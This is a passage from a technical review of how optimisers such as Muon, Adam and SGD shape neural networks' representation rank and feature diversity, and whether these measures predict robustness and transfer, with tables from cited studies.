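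McGinnis, Hölzl and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Rank for High-Fidelity Implicit Neural Representations*, came closer to a causal test. Each of their networks stores one image by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its colour. Plain ReLU networks tend to produce blurred images, and the stable rank of their hidden layers collapses during training with Adam. With Muon, the rank stayed high and the squared error was about five times smaller across 24 photographs. They also kept the rank high in other ways while training with Adam. Batch normalisation gave the highest rank of all but improved the images only marginally, because it held the layers close to their starting state. A high rank was therefore not enough by itself to improve the images much, even though fine detail requires many directions.

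A more even spectrum may not be ideal for language models either. *HTMuon* describes a variant of Muon that moves the updates back towards a heavy-tailed spectrum, with a few large singular values and many small ones. Models trained with this variant had lower perplexity on clean text than those trained with Muon at every size tested. The difference was 0.92 for a model with 60 million weights.

### Rare knowledge in language models

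Web text contains a few very common words and topics and many rare ones. The proofs about spectral descent suggest that Muon will learn the rare ones sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, report that Muon learns rare classes more effectively than Adam and that its weight matrices have a more even spectrum. They also prove that, in a one-layer model that stores associations between items, Muon learns all classes at a similar rate however the network encodes them. Adam can leave large differences between classes, depending on the encoding, which is the same weakness as its sensitivity to rotated data.

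*Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers knew every fact in the training data. They invented 8,192 people and gave each six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, for 49,152 facts in total. They then trained a small language model, with 35 million weights, on randomly chosen facts from this set. To answer correctly, the model has to recognise which person and which attribute the question is about. Each attribute appears about 1,400 times as often as each person, so knowledge about individual people is rarer in the data.

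With all three optimisers, the model learned the attributes much better than it learned the people. Errors about the people hardly fell before step 10,000 with SGD but fell much earlier with Muon. After step 30,000, SGD, AdamW and Muon had all reached similar accuracy. This matches the linear theory, in which spectral descent changes the order of learning but not the end point. The order can still matter, since a large language model's training may end long before it has seen every rare fact often enough to learn it.

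There is also evidence that Muon's advantage is fairly uniform. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* trained one model with Muon and another with Adam, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and compared their losses on many separate batches of validation text. The gap of 0.07 was nearly constant across batches. If Muon had learned different features from Adam, one might expect it to do much better on some text and no better on other text. But the result is not evidence against differences on rare tokens, because each batch mixes many kinds of text. For example, if rare facts make up 1% of the tokens in every batch, a large improvement of 1 in their loss would lower each batch's loss by only 0.01.

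### Changing the optimiser after pretraining

Fine-tuning experiments show that Adam and Muon leave a language model's weights in different states. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) reports that switching to Muon without other changes to fine-tune a model pretrained with Adam gives worse results than continuing with Adam. The switch disrupts knowledge from pretraining, and larger updates disrupt more of it. LoRA, which restricts each change in the weights to a few directions, narrowed the gap.

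*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) similarly reports that models forget less when fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining, and looks for the cause in the models' weights and activations. The weight matrices had a stable rank of 115 after pretraining with Muon and 66 with AdamW. The AdamW model's activations were much sparser, with more of them close to zero for any given text.

This is among the most direct comparisons of how two optimisers affect the internals of a language model, but it provides little evidence about feature diversity. A higher stable rank in the weights need not mean a higher rank in the activations, and in Ruan and colleagues' larger model the activations hardly differed between optimisers. Sparse activations could mean that a model has fewer features, or that it has just as many and uses only a few at a time.

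The disadvantage of switching optimisers may come mostly from how the learning rate is tuned. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* found that keeping the same optimiser was better when all models continued pretraining at the same learning rate. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned the rate for each combination of optimisers, although models that kept their optimiser still forgot less of their earlier training. These results are compatible with Qu and colleagues' findings, because a lower learning rate also makes the updates smaller.

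### Features found by interpretability tools

A more direct way to compare two language models would be to look for individual features in each. Researchers often do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to describe a model's hidden states using only a few active units at a time. Ideally, each unit stands for one recognisable feature. If Adam and Muon led to different features, sparse autoencoders should find units in one model that have no counterpart in the other. The comparison would ideally use models with equal loss.

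Existing experiments mostly change the optimiser used to train the analysis tool rather than the model it analyses. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) used Muon to train autoencoders on the hidden states of an already trained language model, and reports that they sometimes converged five times as fast as with Adam. Training the autoencoders faster does not change the language model's features.

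Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, compared the features that a tool of this kind learns with SGD and with Adam. His network has a single layer of 64 ReLU units and takes images of handwritten digits directly as input. Ordinary autoencoders learn by reconstructing their input, but this one has no reconstruction step. It minimises

L = −log Σ exp(−dⱼ) − Σ log Var(dⱼ) + ‖Corr(d) − I‖²

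where dⱼ is the output of unit j, and a low output means that the unit matches the image. The first term rewards having at least one good match, the second keeps every unit's output varying between images, and the third penalises units that duplicate one another. To test the features, Oursland trained a linear classifier on the 64 outputs.

| Learning rate | Loss, SGD | Loss, Adam | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, Adam |
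|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −520 | −745 | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | −676 | −999 | 92.6% | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | −795 | −1,215 | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | −967 | −1,420 | 93.5% | 93.1% |

Adam reached a much lower loss than SGD at every learning rate, but its best accuracy was no higher. Oursland does not establish why Adam's loss was lower. The overall size of the weights could be one reason. Doubling all weights and biases doubles every output and quadruples its variance, which lowers the second term by 64 × ln 4, or about 89. The correlations stay the same, and the first term stays between −4.2 and 0 as long as at least one unit outputs zero. The loss can therefore keep falling without any change in the features. At a learning rate of 0.1, the whole gap of 453 in loss would be explained if Adam's outputs were about 34 times as large as SGD's.

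The accuracy test was also not very sensitive. A linear classifier on the raw pixels already reaches about 92%, and all eight settings fall within 1.6 points of it, so even a large difference between the learned features might not have shown up.

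## Whether feature diversity predicts robustness

Ruan and colleagues found that Muon gave networks a higher effective rank and slightly better results on corrupted data and new tasks, but a comparison of three optimisers cannot show that effective rank predicts those results. A fair test would cover many models and specify the distribution shift in advance. It would compute the diversity measure on data from the training distribution, because anyone with labelled data from the new distribution can measure accuracy there directly. The measure would also have to predict differences in robustness that ordinary test accuracy does not, since more accurate models tend to do better on shifted data.

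The shift has to be named because different shifts favour different networks. Four kinds come up in this literature:

- Corruption, such as noise or blur, makes features harder to recognise but leaves the classes unchanged.
- A reversed spurious correlation makes a cue that worked in training point to the wrong label.
- Transfer requires the network to distinguish new classes, usually after someone trains a new last layer.
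- New combinations pair familiar parts in ways that did not occur in training, as in the routing task.

Suppose one Waterbirds network uses only the bird and another uses both the bird and the background. The first will do better on birds with the wrong background, but the second may do better on blurred photographs in which the bird is hard to see and the background still matches. Ranking the networks by the number of features that affect their output would then give the wrong order for one of the two tests.

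### Class geometry and transfer

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair test. The researchers trained several types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 with SGD and AdamW, using four learning rates, four weight decays and three random seeds for each. All the networks had at least 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy. The researchers measured the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10 images, then trained a new last layer to classify CIFAR-100 or ImageNet images and recorded its accuracy.

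Their main measures describe the cloud of activations that each class forms. They extend the earlier formula for how easily a linear classifier can separate these clouds:

capacity = Ψ(1 + 1/R²) / D

R and D are again the radius and dimension of the clouds. The new factor Ψ, called *utility*, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the clouds shrink without becoming easier to separate.

Networks with a higher dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 did better on the new classes, across architectures and with both optimisers. The participation ratio of each class's cloud also predicted transfer well. CIFAR-10 test accuracy was a weak and inconsistent predictor, and a measure of neural collapse was less reliable than the dimension.

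A higher dimension helps with new classes even though, by the formula, it makes the training classes harder to separate. A likely reason is that variation within a class can be useful for other tasks. If a network maps every car to the same point, no new last layer can distinguish one model of car from another. But untrained networks also have clouds of very high dimension and transfer poorly, so the measure is only useful for comparing networks that are about equally accurate on the training task.

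The correlation does not show that low dimension causes poor transfer. Within each architecture, the networks differed in learning rate, weight decay and random seed, and these settings could affect geometry and transfer separately. Weight decay in particular could do this, because Zhang and Bottou found that it greatly reduced transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although it did not always work. Besides the type of shift, the two tests differ in the last layer. Transfer uses a new last layer, which can draw on any feature in the representation, so the result mostly depends on which features the network holds. For corrupted images, the researchers kept the original last layer, so accuracy depended on the features that layer used.

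In the earlier experiment by Chou and colleagues, extremely rich training also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 but not on ordinary or corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In the ResNet-18, the CIFAR-100 clouds had gained dimensions. This is compatible with the later finding that more dimensions on CIFAR-10 predict success. Variation within a new class makes that class harder to separate, but variation within a training class may preserve distinctions that a new task needs.

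### A test on pretrained networks

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues also tested their measures on 20 ImageNet architectures for which PyTorch provides an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers predicted that the set with the higher dimension and utility would transfer better to nine other datasets. They made no prediction when the two measures disagreed or the differences were within the estimation error.

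The geometric rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The researchers report that choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37%, but that figure appears to cover all 20 architectures, while the geometric rule produced a choice for 14. (The paper's text gives this number as 15, but its results list 14.) The table compares the two rules on the same 14 architectures.

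| Architectures | Comparisons | Geometric rule right | Higher ImageNet accuracy right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten convolutional networks, older weights predicted | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Three vision transformers, older weights predicted | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| Wide ResNet, newer weights predicted | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 126 | 92 | 40 |

The geometric rule did much better overall, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons, only seven fewer, and the whole difference comes from the Wide ResNet. The rule was still useful, because nobody would have known in advance to prefer the older weights. But eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet, and the newer weights may share features of their training recipe that both shrink the clouds and harm transfer. On the vision transformers, the rule did no better than guessing.

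The results also varied by task. The newer weights did better on pictures of pets for 11 of the 14 architectures, but on aircraft for only four. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so the pets task is probably closer to it, and higher ImageNet accuracy carries over more easily. For one RegNet, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 82.7% and pets accuracy from 92.7% to 93.1%, but lowered aircraft accuracy from 41.8% to 28.0%.

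These differences apply to frozen representations. When the researchers fine-tuned whole networks on images of flowers and cars, the older and newer weights led to similar accuracy, although networks that started from the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

### Rank as a predictor

Other researchers have tried to predict performance from the rank of the whole representation. A popular measure is RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues introduced in 2023 for image networks that learn without labels. Such networks can fail by representing all inputs along only a few directions, so a low rank is a warning sign. RankMe applies Roy and Vetterli's effective rank to a network's activations for a set of inputs, usually without subtracting their mean.

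*Mind the Gap* (2026) uses RankMe to assess networks for microscope images of tissue, and cites several benchmarks in which RankMe correlated strongly with performance on later tasks. Such correlations may add little information beyond the pretraining loss. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) notes that earlier work on speech found a good correlation between rank and later performance but did not report how well the pretraining loss correlated with that performance.

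*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines 108 language models with 4 to 75 million weights, not counting embeddings, trained with different amounts of text, batch sizes, weight decays and learning rates. It compares task performance with the effective rank of the matrix that turns the last hidden state into word scores, and concludes that rank is "predictive but not deterministic". Model size may account for part of the correlation, since larger models usually have more directions available and perform better. The study measures the rank of weights, which can differ from the rank of activations, and does not test a particular distribution shift.

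Feature diversity can even rise as a model gets worse. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a set of instructions and answers. One version was trained on only eight examples, repeated many times. Its loss on unseen text from the same collection was 4.43, compared with 2.53 after normal fine-tuning, which makes its perplexity almost seven times as high. Yet RankMe with the mean subtracted rose from 813 to 878, and an effective rank based on variances rose from 175 to 329. All three runs showed this pattern, so someone choosing a model by either measure would have picked the worst one.

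A learning rate 15 times too high also damaged the model, but the centred RankMe fell. In a second set of runs, where the damage began after 300 steps of normal fine-tuning, the centred RankMe fell in all three runs, but the original RankMe rose in two. Whether RankMe rose or fell therefore depended on both the type of damage and the formula. Wang tested only one small model and did not test transfer or a distribution shift, but the results show that a higher rank does not reliably indicate a better representation.

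Depending on the formula, a single dominant direction can also obscure the rest of the representation. In a middle layer of the original Qwen model, one direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance. The variance-based effective rank was therefore 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, while RankMe was 120. After Wang scaled every token's hidden state to the same length, the variance-based effective rank was 309 and RankMe was 718.

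*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) explains why a higher rank can help one task and hurt another even if the information stays the same. Suppose a representation contains two independent factors with different variances, and a linear model predicts one of them with a fixed penalty on large weights. If the penalty is 1 and the predicted factor's variance is λ, the error is 1/(1 + λ)² of the target's variance. The penalty has more effect on low-variance factors because the model needs larger weights to predict them.

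| Variances of the two factors | Effective rank | Error when predicting the stronger factor | Error when predicting the weaker factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.96 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

Raising the rank makes the weaker factor easier to predict and the stronger one harder. Without the penalty, the prediction error would be zero for both factors at either rank. A correlation between rank and transfer therefore depends on whether the new tasks require the weaker directions.

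### Training a second network on unused features

Interventions can provide better evidence than correlations. Morwani and colleagues propose OrthoP, which trains one network, finds the input directions it relies on, and removes those directions from the data before training a second network. It then averages the two networks' class scores to make the final prediction. They applied OrthoP to small networks on top of a frozen ResNet-50, using the same datasets as their swap tests.

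To test whether the two networks differed, they divided the number of mistakes the networks shared by the total for the network that made fewer. The *mistake diversity* is one minus this fraction. They also measured the correlation between the two networks' scores within each class.

| Data | Mistake diversity, independent training | Mistake diversity, OrthoP | Score correlation, independent training | Score correlation, OrthoP |
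|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 3.9% | 21.2% | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 6.6% | 11.4% | 99.3% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds | 2.9% | 14.5% | 99.7% | 93.8% |

Networks with different random starting weights were nearly identical. OrthoP made them differ more, but they still shared most of their mistakes.

Morwani and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the ResNet-50 features and plotted accuracy against the noise level. They found that the OrthoP pair was much more robust than a pair of independently trained networks. Both pairs averaged the outputs of their two networks, so the number of networks does not explain the gain.

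A simple calculation shows why using different directions helps. Suppose two networks each use one direction, where the label contributes +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each network is then right 84% of the time. If both use the same direction, they receive the same noise, so averaging their outputs leaves accuracy at 84%. If they use different directions with independent noise, averaging reduces the noise and raises accuracy to 92%. A single network that used both directions equally would also reach 92%.

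This is good evidence that using more features protects against random noise. But the noise was in the ResNet-50 features rather than the pixels, so the test only partly resembles image corruption. It also doesn't show what would happen if a spurious correlation reversed. If the first network had learned to recognise birds, OrthoP could push the second towards using the background, and averaging the two would make predictions worse for birds against unusual backgrounds.

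### Combining separately trained networks

Zhang and Bottou trained several ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, without otherwise trying to make them different. They then joined the features from the networks' last hidden layers into one list and trained a new last layer on it for each task. The table gives accuracy in per cent. iNaturalist is a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

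| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 | 90.6 |
| One ResNet-50, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.6 | 37.3 | 72.7 | 90.9 |
| Four, trained together | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 |
| Four, trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 93.1 |
| Ten, trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 | 93.8 |

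The four separate networks have about as many weights as the wide one. They made only 2.5% fewer errors on ImageNet but 15% to 24% fewer on the other three datasets, so better accuracy on ImageNet is unlikely to explain the gain on the others. Zhang and Bottou's theory predicts this pattern. If two representations both reach the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, combining them cannot reduce that loss, but each may contain features the other lacks that are useful on another distribution.

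The comparison with four networks trained together is especially useful because the architecture is the same. One of the four contributed nearly all of the combined performance, and their separate ImageNet accuracies differed by as much as 73 points. Once one part of the network had reduced the loss, little training signal remained for the others to learn either the same features or different ones.

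A single training run also seems to discard useful features. Zhang and Bottou saved five versions of one network while training it at a high learning rate. On tasks with only a few labelled images per class, joining the features of these versions worked about as well as joining those of five separately trained networks, and much better than using the best single version.

When the researchers fine-tuned each network separately, plain ensembling, which averages the networks' predictions, worked almost as well as training one last layer on all their features. Fine-tuning the joined networks as a single large network worked very poorly. The researchers suggest that this again removed features that were redundant for the new task.

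Comparing ensembles of the same size can show whether diversity matters beyond the number of networks. Zhang and Bottou make this comparison on Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. They trained on images from three hospitals and tested on another. With hyperparameters tuned on the training hospitals, ordinary training reached 66.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs. Joining the features of 20 networks raised accuracy to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points, so part of the benefit was protection against an unlucky run.

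They also used *distillation*, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of several others. Distilling two ordinary networks gave 66.9% accuracy, no real improvement on ordinary training. An earlier method, Bonsai, uses the same kind of distillation but first trains the networks on reweighted data to make them learn different features. Two rounds of this gave 78.2%. The 11-point gap is large compared with the standard deviations of 4.8 and 2.6, and suggests that deliberately making networks learn different features can help more than just adding another network. However, this result comes from one dataset, and Bonsai's lead over the 20 joined networks is too small to be clear.

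### Low rank and the wrong feature

The interventions added features that proved useful, but a rank measure doesn't show whether a network has learned the right features. For example, when Nam and colleagues trained networks on digit images with the label written into ten pixels, the fully trained network used only ten features and generalised worse than the lazy one.

This network scored as rich on D, the low-rank measure, because D compares the hidden layer with the network's own output. The hidden layer had only the directions the output needed, but the output depended on pixels that were meaningless in the test. A network that classified the digits correctly could also use ten directions and have the same D.

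Nam and colleagues therefore also measured *feature quality*, which is how well the strongest directions in the hidden layer can express the correct labels. On the test images, the ten strongest directions of the fully trained network were irrelevant to the digit. This measure identifies the problem, but it requires correct labels for the shifted data, so researchers cannot use it to predict a failure.

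The result does not mean that low rank is generally harmful. On ordinary MNIST images, a fully trained convolutional network was more accurate than one with only its last layer trained, although its D was much lower (0.043 versus 0.51). Training only the last layer did better when the images had an added cue that later failed.

Lazy training does not guarantee robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved that very small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can fool two-layer ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. For an input of length 1 with d coordinates, a change of length about 1/√d is enough to reverse the predicted label with high probability, provided the network is wide but not extremely wide. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, that is about 4% of the image's length, ignoring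 the constant in the theorem.

A small change to the input has to follow the output's gradient to have a large effect. In this setting, the output has a size of about 1 and its gradient has a length of about √d, so a step of length 1/√d along the gradient can change the output by about 1. A random change of the same size would have much less effect. Broad use of the input can therefore protect a network against the failure of one cue but leave it vulnerable to an attack that changes many pixels slightly. In the experiments, networks became more robust as their weights moved further from their starting values.

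### Features that the output ignores

A representation can contain a core feature that has no effect on the predicted label, even when the last layer is as good as possible for the training data. Suppose a hidden layer provides two yes-or-no signals. The core signal is right 90% of the time, the spurious one is right 95% of the time in training, and their errors are independent. The best classifier weights each signal by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

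core: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2

spurious: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9

When the signals disagree, the classifier always follows the spurious one. It is right 95% of the time on the training distribution but wrong on every example where the spurious signal is wrong. Retraining the last layer on data where the spurious signal is right only half the time reduces that signal's weight to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Accuracy is then 90% in every group, though the hidden layer has not changed.

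Making the core signal more reliable could also solve the problem. If it were right 97% of the time, its weight would be 3.5, and it would determine the prediction whenever the two signals disagreed. A moderate improvement in the representation may therefore not change worst-group accuracy unless it makes the core signal more reliable than the spurious one. This may partly explain why Adam's advantage on Dominoes appeared mainly in decoded accuracy. Real networks are more complicated because their signals are graded and they may memorise the training examples on which the spurious feature fails.

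Retraining the last layer is enough when a weighted sum of the hidden activations can express the core feature, the retraining data include enough examples in which the spurious feature is uninformative or wrong, and the core feature can still be read from the activations after the shift. In the example, more data from the original distribution would not help, because the original weights were already the best for that distribution.

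The first condition fails in the limit described by the independent features theorem, where every hidden unit depends on the same coordinate. Fixing this requires training the earlier layers again or adding features from another network, as Zhang and Bottou did. The condition can also fail in practice if the core feature is present only in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. If the feature is present but weak, retraining the classifier may require a smaller weight penalty or more examples.

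The third condition often fails for corrupted images because noise or blur can damage the core feature before it reaches the last layer. New combinations can cause a different problem, as in the routing task, where the network trained with spectral descent had a higher effective rank but had not learned a common code for its sources. Reweighting its final outputs would not have created one.
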